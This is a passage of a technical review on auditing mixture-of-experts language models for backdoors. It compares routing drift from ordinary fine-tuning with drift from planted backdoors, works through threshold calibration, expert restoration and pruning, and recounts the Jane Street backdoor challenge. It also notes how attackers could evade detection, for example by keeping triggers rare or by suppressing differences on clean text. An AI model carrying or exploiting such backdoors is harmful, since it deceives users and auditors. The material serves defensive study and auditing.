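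Kim and colleagues also report a strong correlation between routing drift and unsafe answers. Both increase as training continues, so some correlation would appear even if neither caused the other. Their defence, SafeMoE, gives better evidence that routing matters. At intervals during fine-tuning, it trains the model to move its router probabilities on 100 harmful instructions back towards their original values. In OLMoE, this reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 62% to 5%, while the score for summarising conversations fell only from 49.3 to 48.9.

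The two models learned the task about equally well, but their routing on harmful instructions drifted by very different amounts. The size of harmless drift therefore depends on the training method as well as the data, so an auditor may not be able to apply a figure measured for one training recipe to another.

When OLMoE was fine-tuned on the SAMSum mixture, the drift was much larger in the upper layers. Applying SafeMoE only to layers 8 to 15, the upper half of the model, made it about as safe as applying SafeMoE to every layer. Kim and colleagues suggest that models mostly distinguish harmful requests from others after the middle layers, so the drift might follow a different pattern across layers for other kinds of prompts.

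### Load balancing during fine-tuning

Developers can keep the load-balancing loss during fine-tuning or drop it, and both choices can change the routing. If we treat the current token fractions as fixed, the slope of the penalty for expert $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{LB}}{\partial P_i} = N f_i$$

In a layer with eight experts, the slope of the penalty with respect to an expert's routing probability is 2.4 if the expert receives 30% of the tokens and 0.16 if it receives 2%. Since the probabilities add up to 1, training can reduce the penalty by moving probability from the busy expert to the rarely used one.

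Pretraining applies this pressure over a broad mixture of text, while fine-tuning on a narrow task applies it to a much less even pattern of usage. On a collection of mathematics problems, He, Ding and colleagues found that expert usage in the original DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a Gini coefficient of 0.43, where 0 means that all experts are used equally and values near 1 mean that very few account for nearly all usage. A balancing penalty on such data would push experts with little role in mathematics to process more of it. The examiner would then see rarely used experts being used more, and an attack on rare experts might look the same.

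Without the load-balancing penalty, a few experts can end up handling more of the task. Honest developers have a good reason to drop the penalty, because balancing the load can conflict with learning the task. When He, Ding and colleagues removed it, average accuracy on seven arithmetic tests rose from 65.3% to 70.4% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 56.4% to 59.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE.

DeepSeek-V3 balances the load in another way. It adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, but computes the gate weights from the original scores. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one. In the three-expert example, a bias of 0.05 for expert 3 would raise its selection score from 1.49 to 1.54, ahead of expert 2 at 1.52. The hidden state, the router weights and the probabilities computed from the original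 scores would not change.

An examiner who finds rising usage should therefore compare these biases directly. If a developer keeps adjusting them during fine-tuning on a narrow task, the biases can favour experts rarely used on that task. ExpertCondenser does the opposite, lowering the biases for experts that contribute little so that the model uses those experts even less.

### New subjects, languages and formats

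A model often learns several tasks one after another, and each new task can change how it routes inputs from earlier ones. *SAME* studied this in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an image-and-text model without experts. The researchers added small LoRA experts and a router, then trained the model on eight tasks in sequence, starting with answering science questions. After each later task, they reran the first task's test questions and recorded which experts the model used.

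Expert usage on the science questions moved steadily further from its original pattern, although the questions never changed. The researchers then froze the experts after each task and retrained only the router on the science questions. Accuracy still fell from one task to the next, so the experts had also lost some of their earlier abilities. These experts and their router were new additions, so the drift may be larger than in a model that had experts throughout pretraining. But the experiment shows that harmless changes can accumulate. A downloaded model that has been fine-tuned several times may differ from its original base for reasons unrelated to the latest round.

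The remedy in *SAME* relies on router updates having no effect on hidden states at right angles to them. The method estimates which directions the hidden states have mostly occupied so far and scales the router's updates along them. It can update the router in the remaining directions with almost no effect on earlier inputs. Adding this step alone raised average accuracy over the eight tasks from 50.6% to 61.3%. In an audit, a harmless router update can therefore have a strong effect on one kind of text and be almost undetectable on another.

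If fine-tuning on a new language gives its tokens hidden states quite unlike those of English tokens, routing could change greatly in that language and little in English. If the two languages share many features, routing in English should change more. An examiner who tests a multilingual model only in English would miss a change concentrated in another language, and averaging over languages would make that change look smaller.

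Training can also change the format of a model's answers. In *SAME*, the science questions required answers in capital letters, but the second task mostly taught the model to answer in lower case. After that task, 70.6% of the science answers with correct content counted as wrong because of their letter case. This is another reason to compare the two models on identical text.

Even if the weights don't change, a different mixture of prompts can move expert usage as far as a trigger does. Wang and colleagues found an OLMoE expert that processed 4.5% of tokens on general instructions and 72.3% on chat conversations. If conversations made up 10% of the tokens and general instructions the rest, this expert would process 11.3% of all tokens. Raising the share of conversations to 20% would increase this to 18.1%. That 6.8-point rise is larger than the 5.9 points that the trigger added to the most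 affected expert in their backdoored OLMoE model.

Changing the system prompt can have a similar effect, even if the user's text stays the same. Chat models often receive this text before the user's message, and it describes how they should behave. Kim and colleagues used a different default prompt for each of three models, and the one for DeepSeek-V2-Lite also includes an instruction to refuse certain questions. As with chat templates, the examiner should use the same system prompt for both models.

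### Reinforcement learning

*Audio-DeepThinker* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, a model that processes text and sound, to reason about audio before answering. The model has 48 layers with 128 experts each. It was trained first on 39,412 fairly simple questions, then on 29,483 harder ones. Its accuracy on the paper's main test rose from 70.1% to 74.0%.

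They measured how much each part of the model had changed by dividing the size of the change in its weights by the size of the original weights:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert_2}{\lVert W_{\text{before}} \rVert_2}$$

The table gives the approximate results as percentages, from the first layer to one of the last.

| Stage | Change in router weights, first → late layers | Change in expert weights, first → late layers |
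|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% → 0.18% | 0.11% → 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.02% → 0.16% | 0.08% → 0.05% |

In the late layers, reinforcement learning changed the routers about three times as much as the experts, relative to their size. He, Li and colleagues conclude that it mainly reorganised the routing and left the experts' knowledge largely intact. But in the first layer, the experts changed about four times as much as the router. The researchers also measured changes in weights, not in which experts the routers selected. A small change in router weights might switch the experts selected for many tokens or for none, depending on how often the experts' scores are close together.

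Another of their measurements suggests that the router weights may not be the main cause of any change in selections. They ran the same inputs through the model before and after the first stage and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the hidden states. The distance was about 0.025 in an early layer and 0.061 in the last, which correspond to turns of about 13 and 20 degrees. If the hidden states kept the same length, they changed by 22% to 35% of their size, while the router weights changed by at most about 0.18%.

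The effect on a score also depends on the direction of each change. In a hidden state with thousands of numbers, most directions have little effect on the gap between two given experts, so a turn of 13 degrees matters less than in the two-number example. Still, the difference is so large that altered hidden states probably account for more of the change in routing than the retrained router weights do. If so, comparing router weights with the base model's would miss most of the cause of harmless drift.

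### Harmless drift that resembles a backdoor

Fine-tuning may turn a rarely used expert into a common one because the expert is useful. He, Ding and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing the least-used experts from models without retraining them. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, removing the 8 least-used of the 32 experts in each layer reduced average accuracy on seven arithmetic tests from 77.9% to 64.5%. Rarely used experts can therefore hold knowledge that matters for a task, and fine-tuning could lead the router to use them more, so higher usage of a rare expert in a fine-tuned model is not in itself suspicious.

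Harmless training also commonly changes only a few experts. The ESFT method trains the experts that a task uses most and freezes the others. He, Li and colleagues found that in the late layers of the audio model, many experts had hardly changed and a few had changed moderately, although nobody had chosen those experts in advance. Someone comparing expert weights would see a few altered experts among many intact ones, much as in a model whose attacker had trained two experts in one layer.

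Drift concentrated in a few layers is just as ambiguous. The upper layers of OLMoE drifted most in the safety experiment, so a peak there may be normal. A peak in the middle of a model may also be normal, even though the best-documented attack on Mixtral usually modified layer 12 of 32. The second stage of audio training produced a similar pattern in the hidden states. Their cosine distance from the first-stage model reached 0.035 to 0.040 around layers 20 to 24 of 48, fell to about 0.030, and rose again to 0.049 at the end. These figures describe hidden states, not expert usage, but a mid-model peak like this could easily affect the routers in those layers.

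A backdoor triggered by a theme might change routing only on texts about that theme. Honest training on a specialised subject can do the same, as the router update in the three-expert example shows, and so can a safety measure. SafeMoE sometimes raised the probability of the experts most associated with harmful requests above its original level. This slightly improved safety but also made routing on those requests more concentrated than in the original model. An examiner who didn't know about the defence would see a few experts gaining influence on one topic.

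A model's advertised purpose can help in interpreting this last pattern. If a model is fine-tuned on medical questions, a large change in routing on medical text is unsurprising, but a change confined to, say, texts about one company would need another explanation. Routing can also drift harmlessly on topics missing from the training data, though. Training on Alpaca's general instructions changed the routing of harmful requests in all three models that Kim and colleagues tested.

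## Setting a threshold and testing it against harmless fine-tunes

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's routing, so a difference between a suspect model and its base is evidence of a backdoor only if it is larger than harmless training would produce. An examiner has to set the threshold for that difference by measuring models without a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues did this, their routing measures failed, but a measure of the experts' outputs did better.

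### Why no fixed cut-off works

A cosine similarity below, say, 0.95 doesn't always mean tampering, because the normal value depends on the model, the prompts, the measure, and the software that runs the model. The cosine will rarely fall below 0.95 in a layer with eight experts in fairly even use, but an ordinary fine-tune for a new task might push it below that in a layer with 64 unevenly used experts. Other internal measurements have the same problem. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) measured how much attention flows from later text into a marked passage, relative to the text just before it, and found averages from 0.76 to 1.97 in clean models of different families.

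Simulated routing doesn't provide a usable cut-off either. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* uses two simulated baselines, one that shuffles the expert assignments within each layer and one that selects experts at random with the same layer totals. These are useful for checking whether routing depends on the prompt. But a fine-tuned model will nearly always resemble its base more than shuffled routing does, with or without a backdoor, so an examiner who used these baselines as a cut-off would pass almost every model.

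Setting the threshold from the untouched base model has the opposite fault. Two runs of the base model differ only through rounding and similar effects, so a threshold just above that level would flag almost every fine-tuned model. The examiner needs the null distribution for a fine-tuned model, meaning the range of scores to expect from one fine-tuned without a backdoor.

### Choosing the control

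The natural control is a matched benign fine-tune. For each pair of model and task, Wang and colleagues trained one with the same data, random seed, trainable parts, LoRA settings and amount of training as the backdoored model, but without the poisoned examples. Any difference between the two models is therefore probably due to those examples.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show that comparing a fine-tuned model only with its base can mislead. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model without experts, and tested several methods of identifying what fine-tuning had changed. For each backdoor they also trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned weights have learned to respond to it. For some backdoors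 it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found text that the model learned to read during training, whether or not that text activated anything malicious. The controls also ruled out another apparent detection, in which refusal words appeared in a model with a backdoor for harmful requests.

This control is stricter than a matched benign fine-tune. Wang and colleagues trained their harmless model without the trigger, so exposure to the trigger alone could explain any difference between their two models. That would make a detector look better than it is, but the routing measures still failed.

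An examiner with a downloaded model can't build either control exactly, because the trigger, the training data, the seed and usually most of the settings are unknown. If the model's published description names the task and the training method, the examiner can fine-tune the base on similar public data. But Kim and colleagues showed experimentally that the amount of harmless drift depends on the recipe as well as the task, so one approximate control isn't enough. It would be better to train several with different learning rates, amounts of training and trainable parts, and to treat the full range of their scores as normal.

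Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared a few hundred backdoored models with clean fine-tunes, again without using routing. They measured the strength of each model's refusal direction, a pattern in the hidden state associated with refusing requests. For most of the six base models, the backdoored versions matched the clean one almost exactly on this measure. The others showed a gap in the middle layers, but the researchers considered it too small to use for detection. They also warn that a search for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false positives, because ordinary models already contain countless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, a model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:".

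### Calibrating at the 95th percentile

The usual way to set a threshold is to score a set of harmless cases and take the 95th percentile, the value that 5% of them exceed. The threshold should then flag about 5% of new harmless cases of the same kind. The share of harmless cases it actually flags is the false-positive rate, and the share of backdoored cases it flags is the detection rate.

With a small calibration set, the false-positive rate can end up far from 5%. Wang and colleagues used 100 calibration prompts, so only about five scores determined where the threshold fell. Suppose it is the 95th of 100 scores in ascending order. If the scores are independent, the chance that a new harmless score exceeds it has a beta distribution:

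$$\text{false-positive rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(6, 95)$$

This distribution has a mean of 5.9%, and 95% of it lies between 2.2% and 11.3%. An examiner who aims for 5% could therefore get twice that rate without knowing it. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the range would be 3.8% to 6.5%.

More prompts make the threshold more precise for prompts. A verdict on a checkpoint needs a null distribution made of checkpoints, with one score for each harmless fine-tune. If the examiner has $m$ harmless fine-tunes, and $b$ of them score at least as high as the suspect, then

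$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

is a valid p-value, provided that a harmless suspect would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With one control, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, however large the difference. With four controls it is 1/5. An examiner needs 19 harmless fine-tunes before even the most extreme suspect can reach the 5% level. For a model as large as Mixtral this is a lot of training, although LoRA makes it cheaper.

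The ranking condition is also hard to meet. A harmless suspect trained on Polish legal documents isn't equally likely to take any rank among 19 fine-tunes that classify English news articles. It may well score highest because its task is further from the base model's training data.

### False flags among many experts

If an examiner tests each expert separately at the 5% level used earlier, about 51 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts and 13 of Mixtral's 256 would exceed their thresholds by chance. These averages are correct even though the experts in a layer aren't independent (their frequencies have a fixed sum), but dependence can make the count vary more from model to model. If an attacker had modified two experts in OLMoE and the test caught both, they would be among about 53 flagged experts.

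Testing whole layers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Testing many kinds of prompts raises the same problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scores 518 groups of prompts on different themes and marks the level that the top 5% would reach. About 26 groups would exceed that level by chance, so a group's exact score or its rank among the 518 is more informative than whether it exceeded the level.

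The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For OLMoE this leaves 0.005% per expert, and the ranking method above would need 20,479 harmless fine-tunes to reach it. A more practical solution is to reduce each model to one number before testing. The examiner can divide each expert's change in usage, $\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$, by its typical size in harmless fine-tunes, $s_i^{(\ell)}$, and keep only the largest result:

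$$M = \max_{\ell,\, i} \frac{\left|\Delta_i^{(\ell)}\right|}{s_i^{(\ell)}}$$

Harmless models also have large values of $M$, but the comparison is fair because the examiner treats every model the same way. With 19 harmless fine-tunes, a suspect whose $M$ exceeds all of theirs is significant at the 5% level in a single test. The typical sizes should come from a separate set of harmless models, since a model that helped set the scale will look less unusual than a new one.

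Each extra measure, prompt set or layer range is another test, so the examiner should run the whole procedure, including any search for the most suspicious layer, on every harmless model as well as the suspect.

### Several references, and contaminated ones

Matched benign fine-tunes help the examiner interpret how the suspect differs from a reference model, but the reference could be faulty too. If the attacker planted the backdoor before the two models diverged, both contain it, and any trace of it cancels out when the examiner subtracts one profile from the other. A reference that has drifted for some harmless reason can instead cause a false positive, because the suspect looks unusual for not sharing the drift.

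Using several references helps with the second error. If a change appears relative to one reference but not to three others, that one reference is probably responsible. But the references for a routing audit all have to descend from the same base model, so requiring several to agree can't reveal a backdoor that they all inherited from it. An examiner can't add a reference from an unrelated model family, as they could in other kinds of audit, because separately trained models have no common numbering of experts and often have different numbers of experts.

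The examiner should at least get the reference from its original publisher and compare its checksum, a short code computed from the file, with the published one. A match rules out later tampering with the file, but the original release could still contain a backdoor.

### The test on Mixtral

Wang and colleagues ran their test on Mixtral with the news dataset AGNews. Their backdoored model had modified experts 6 and 7 in layer 12, and the control was the matched benign fine-tune. They compared both models with a trusted checkpoint on the same clean prompts and gave each prompt three scores: the JS divergence between the router's probabilities, the drift in how often the router selected each expert, and the change in the size (norm) of the experts' outputs. They also combined all three into one score.

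They used 100 clean prompts to set thresholds at the 95th percentile of the benign model's scores, and another 200 to test them.

| Score | AUROC (95% interval) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router JS divergence | 0.427 (0.369–0.482) | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Top-k frequency drift | 0.494 (0.443–0.548) | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Expert-output norm | 0.883 (0.847–0.917) | 55.0% | 1.0% |
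| Combined | 0.729 (0.678–0.779) | 13.0% | 8.5% |

Neither routing score was useful here. Frequency drift, which is closest to the routing profiles an examiner would normally compare, had an AUROC almost exactly at chance. Its threshold flagged 15 of the 200 prompts in the backdoored model and 18 in the harmless one. Router divergence flagged 6 and 12, respectively. An examiner relying on either score would have found the harmless model slightly more suspicious.

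The output norm did much better, flagging 110 prompts in the backdoored model and only 2 in the harmless one. But it isn't a routing statistic, and a log of expert selections doesn't contain it. Combining it with the routing scores gave worse results, with only 26 prompts detected and 17 false alarms. Uninformative scores add noise, which can hide the signal from a good score if the combination gives them much weight.

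All four thresholds had a target false-positive rate of 5%, but the measured rates ranged from 1% to 9%. Calibrating with only 100 prompts could explain most of this spread. The 1% rate comes from 2 prompts out of 200, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. The output-norm threshold was stricter than intended, so a threshold with a true rate of 5% would probably have detected more than 55%.

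### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Pairing each of the 200 backdoored scores with each of the 200 benign ones gives 40,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.427 means the backdoored score was higher in about 17,100 of them, counting ties as half. The router's probabilities had therefore usually moved further from the trusted checkpoint in the harmless model than in the backdoored one. The interval is entirely below 0.5, so for these two checkpoints the result is probably not just noise from the choice of prompts.

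Reversing the rule to flag models that have drifted unusually little would change 0.427 to 0.573, which is still poor. Choosing the direction after seeing the answer also invalidates the test, and there is no good reason to expect backdoored models to drift less in general. The reversed rule would rate an exact copy of the base model as the most suspicious, because it has not drifted at all.

The shared training recipe is a more likely explanation. The two training runs differed only in the poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the training set, so most of the drift is probably common to both models and the poison adds only a small change. Suppose the common training moves a layer's profile by 4 percentage points of total variation, and the poisoned examples then move it by 0.2 points. If the second change continues in the same direction as the first, the backdoored model ends up 4.2 points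 from the base. If it partly reverses the first, the distance is 3.8 points, and the backdoored model looks less suspicious than its control.

The sizes of the weight changes fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared how much the attack and the matched benign fine-tuning changed the weights in six settings. The median ratio was 1.001, and the attack caused the larger change in only three settings. If the direction of the small extra drift is similarly random, another training run could easily give router divergence an AUROC above 0.5 without making it a more useful detector.

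### Two hundred prompts, one pair of checkpoints

The test covers one attack, one model and one task. Wang and colleagues also designed the attack, so they have some interest in showing that it is hard to detect. Their good result for the output norm is some evidence that they didn't choose weak measures on purpose. Still, an independent group might have tried other measures, such as separate scores for each layer or each rarely used expert. No one seems to have published a comparable test of routing statistics on another attack, model or task.

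A larger problem is that the rates are measured over prompts rather than models. The 55% detection rate means that 55% of the prompts scored above the threshold when one backdoored model processed them, not that the audit would catch 55% of backdoored models. All the reported rates are multiples of half a percent, as one would expect from 200 prompts and a single pair of checkpoints.

The scores on these 200 prompts are not independent, because they all come from the same weights. If an honest developer used a higher learning rate, for instance, the experts' outputs might change more on nearly every prompt, and most of the scores could exceed the threshold together. The examiner therefore can't safely condemn a model just because more than half its prompts are flagged. That rule would work if errors were independent, since a harmless model with a 5% false-positive rate would then have about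 10 flagged prompts and practically no chance of 100 or more.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the average scores of harmless checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and the scores of individual prompts within a checkpoint vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. The average score over $n$ prompts then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}$$

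Using more prompts reduces the second term of the variance, $\sigma_p^2/n$, but not the first, $\sigma_c^2$. Suppose $\sigma_c = 1$, $\sigma_p = 3$ and $n = 200$. An examiner who considers only the spread among prompts calculates a standard error of $3/\sqrt{200} = 0.21$. The true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 9/200} = 1.02$, nearly five times as large. When comparing two harmless checkpoints, a test based on the smaller figure would report a significant difference at the 5% level about 68% of the time.

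The intervals in the table also seem to cover only the variation from the choice of prompts, not the variation from retraining both models with another seed. For an AUROC of 0.883, a standard formula that assumes 200 independent prompts per model gives an interval of 0.849 to 0.917, almost exactly the published one.

The output norm result is encouraging but needs repeating. The backdoored checkpoint clearly differed from one harmless checkpoint, but nobody has shown that it would stand out among twenty. He, Ding and colleagues found that one harmless training method changed the outputs of MoE layers much more than others did, so some harmless models may also score high. Attackers could also adapt. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that methods based on activations or output probabilities could easily fail when the attacker's training discouraged differences from the base model on clean text.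 Nobody has tested the output norm against that kind of attacker.

These doubts affect the routing result less. A detector should at least work when the control model differs from the suspect model only in the poison, since that removes most other sources of variation. Routing statistics failed in this favourable case. They might work better on an attack that changes routing more strongly, but there is no controlled evidence that they do.

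A convincing test would use many backdoored and harmless checkpoints, with different seeds, tasks and training methods. The researchers would set the threshold on one group of harmless models, test it on another, and count each model once. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, they would have to test 59 new harmless models without a false alarm.

### Looking for triggers in individual inputs

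The input audit by Wang and colleagues also used a combined score, tested on the same 200 prompts with and without the trigger. The score's AUROC was 0.576, with an interval of 0.538 to 0.616, so it did better than chance, but it flagged only 18 of the triggered prompts, along with 10 of the clean ones.

In deployment, triggered prompts would be much rarer than clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts contained the trigger, the audit would flag about 9 of them, along with about 495 clean prompts. Fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts would contain the trigger.

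Pooling many inputs could help detection, because triggered inputs might form a group of their own. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that clusters hidden states from a stream of inputs. It was ineffective when 1–5% of the inputs contained the trigger, but became reliable in their test streams at 10% or more. Clustering routing records may not work as well, because expert selections contain less information than hidden states. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would also have little reason to put the trigger in a tenth of all traffic.

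### Classifying requests with RouteScan

Routing can be a good basis for other detectors. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to recognise harmful requests without reading them. The method is meant for a cloud company that must show a regulator how people use its model but doesn't want to hand over users' prompts. It doesn't need the routing log because it counts the threads (small parallel units of work) that the graphics processor assigns to each expert while the model reads a prompt. In a check on OLMoE, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens that the router had sent to the expert.

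RouteScan uses these counts to calculate each expert's share of the work in its layer. It adds four figures per layer that describe how widely the work is spread, for a total of 1,088 numbers for OLMoE. A linear classifier then learns to separate examples of harmful and harmless requests. Lv and colleagues made the harmless examples by replacing the dangerous words in harmful requests and keeping the rest of the phrasing, so the classifier couldn't rely on sentence structure alone.

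They tested four MoE models on two types of graphics processor. Each time, they trained the classifier on several collections of harmful requests and tested it on a collection it hadn't seen. The AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999, far above the 0.576 for backdoor triggers.

RouteScan classifies requests to a model, though, and doesn't judge whether anyone has tampered with the model. Lv and colleagues tested it on openly harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training, but not on backdoor triggers. A harmful request differs from a harmless one in meaning, which can affect the routing of many tokens, while a two-token trigger may affect only a few.

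RouteScan also learns from labelled examples, which an examiner looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. The labels seem to matter a great deal. When Lv and colleagues mapped the thread counts of matched harmful and harmless requests without using the labels, the two kinds overlapped heavily, but a method that used the labels found a direction that separated them well. An examiner without any triggered prompts can't use such a method, and could miss a pattern that would be easy to find with a few hundred examples.

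Even with labels, the threshold was less reliable than the ranking. RouteScan uses the training collections to set the scale for its scores and flags every request that scores above 0.5. In one test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with a type of jailbreak that RouteScan hadn't seen in training, the AUROC was 0.954 but only 84.7% of the decisions were correct. Most harmful requests still scored higher than most harmless ones, but 0.5 was no longer the best threshold for separating them.

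## From a routing difference to evidence of a backdoor

A routing difference above the threshold shows only that a model is unusual. To show that it has a backdoor, an examiner needs an input that produces harmful output in the suspect model but not in the reference, and ideally also the weight changes that cause it. The examiner would naturally compare the two models' weights next, which takes no prompts and often shows exactly where they differ.

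### Comparing the weights

The examiner subtracts each block of the reference model's weights from the matching block in the suspect model, then divides the size of the difference by the size of the reference block. Blocks that stayed frozen during fine-tuning give exactly zero if both models use the same number format, and the examiner can rank the rest by how much they changed. If the suspect model is compressed, the examiner needs a reference compressed in the same way, as with routing profiles.

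On Mixtral and AGNews, Wang and colleagues ranked experts by the change in their weights and, separately, by the change in the size of their outputs. The two modified experts came first and second in both rankings. The weight ranking was an easy test, because the attacker had trained only two of Mixtral's 256 experts and the others' weights hadn't changed.

The matched benign fine-tune trained the same parts of the model on unpoisoned data, so a weight comparison should pick out the same two experts there. The attack and the benign fine-tuning also typically changed the weights by about the same amount. A weight comparison can therefore show which parts of the model someone trained, but not whether the training added a backdoor.

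The location can still be useful. If a developer claims to have trained only the attention modules, a changed expert contradicts that claim. The location also gives the examiner a short list of parts to test.

### Restoring experts from the reference

If two experts look suspicious, the examiner can copy the reference model's weights back into them and leave the rest of the suspect model unchanged. If a harmful behaviour then disappears, it depended on the replaced weights. Wang and colleagues ran this test on three backdoored models, with 200 triggered inputs for each. They also set the modified experts' outputs to zero, and repeated both tests on two experts that the attack had not modified. The table shows how many inputs still produced the attacker's output.

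| Intervention | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Original weights in the modified experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero output from the modified experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original weights in two other experts | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Zero output from two other experts | 197 | 198 | 199 |

Restoring the two experts cut the attack success rate from 98.0–99.5% to zero, though with 200 inputs the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%. The fourth row is a weak control, because the other experts already had their original weights and copying these back changed nothing. The last row is a better control, because it shows that removing just any two experts doesn't stop the attack.

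The restored models weren't clean, because they still contained the attacker's changes to the attention modules. Those changes alone evidently weren't enough for the attack to work. Restoring the attention modules while keeping the modified experts would show whether the attack also depends on attention.

Forcing clean text through the suspicious experts never produced the attacker's output in these models, so an examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't set off the backdoor that way either. The modified experts seem to respond to something in the hidden states of triggered text that is missing from those of clean text.

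The restoration test needs a known trigger. On clean prompts, a backdoored model would produce the harmful output in about 0 of 200 cases both before and after restoration, and so would a harmless model. The examiner can't rely on changes in ordinary answers either, because restoring an expert trained without a backdoor also removes some of what it learned.

Knowing the bad output can partly make up for not knowing the trigger. The examiner can track the probability the model assigns to that output, even if the output never appears, or run an automated search for inputs that make it likely. An input found by the search can replace the trigger in the restoration test. The examiner should run the same search on the reference model, because a long enough search may find strange text that makes a harmless model produce the output too.

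### Pruning and rerouting rare experts

Someone with no reference model could try to disable a backdoor without first proving it exists. Wang and colleagues tested two ways, both based on how often the suspect model uses each expert on clean prompts. Pruning removes every expert whose activation frequency is below 0.25 in Mixtral or 0.125 in OLMoE. Rerouting blocks the two least-used experts in each Mixtral layer, or the eight least-used in each OLMoE layer, and sends their tokens to the highest-scoring experts that remain.

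They measured any loss of performance on three tasks: following general instructions, summarizing text, and classifying products sold on Amazon. A language model rated the answers to instructions for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and ROUGE-1 measured how many words the summaries shared with human ones.

| Model and response | Attack success | Helpfulness | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Product accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
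| Mixtral, none | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
| Mixtral, pruning | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE, none | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE, pruning | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

Pruning stopped the attack but ruined both models. The thresholds, 0.25 and 0.125, help explain the damage. They equal the average usage frequencies in the two models, so pruning removed every expert with below-average use. That can be more than half of a layer if a few heavily used experts raise the average.

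Rerouting did less damage but still reduced performance substantially. OLMoE's summary score fell by 30%. Mixtral lost 18.5 percentage points of accuracy on products, and the attack still worked on 36 of 200 inputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that rerouting suits models with many experts, since blocking two of eight experts disturbs a larger share of the routing.

Both responses also assume that the backdoor is in rarely used experts, and both were tested against an attack that fits this assumption. The backdoored OLMoE model whose modified experts were often used in chat conversations would have been harder to fix. Those experts ranked 35th and 55th of 64 on general instructions. Rerouting blocks only ranks 57 to 64, so it would have missed both if those instructions had been the calibration text. Pruning would have removed both in that case, but it would have kept them if the calibration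 text had been chat conversations.

Retraining on clean data preserves more of the model's usefulness but does little against this attack. After three passes through 4,000 clean instructions, the backdoored Mixtral still had an attack success rate of 92.5%. CROW, the most effective general-purpose defence in the comparison, left the rate at 81.5%.

The researchers could measure these rates only because they knew the trigger. A user who prunes or retrains a suspect model without knowing the trigger can measure how much less useful it becomes, but can't check whether a backdoor remains.

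### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three backdoored language models and invited the public to find the triggers. All three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights, or use an online service to send prompts and record activations. Jane Street also provided a small warm-up model without experts, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original DeepSeek-V3 is public, so entrants had a reference model, as in a checkpoint audit.

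Jane Street published the results in May. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports about 100 entrants.

Finding the changed weights was comparatively easy. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* independently report that only three kinds of weight matrix had changed, all in the attention modules. The routers and experts were identical to those of the public model, so any routing drift would have come from altered hidden states, and restoring experts would have had no effect. These entrants worked with prompts, activations and weights, and did not use counts of expert selections.

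#### How the weights gave away one trigger

Both accounts then tried to read the trigger from the changed weights. If $\Delta W$ is the suspect's weight matrix minus the reference's, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits its effect on a hidden state $h$ into separate parts:

$$\Delta W\, h = \sum_j \sigma_j\, (v_j \cdot h)\, u_j$$

Each part responds to one input direction, $v_j$, and adds a multiple of one output direction, $u_j$, with strength $\sigma_j$. The altered matrix reacts most to tokens whose vectors point along the $v_j$ with the largest $\sigma_j$, so ranking the vocabulary by similarity to that direction might reveal pieces of the trigger.

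This worked for model 1 in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. In layers 3, 4 and 5, the top tokens often contained the letter O or a full stop followed by O. The entrant gave another language model, Gemini, lists of these tokens and model 1's responses to prompts made from them. Gemini suggested Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive.

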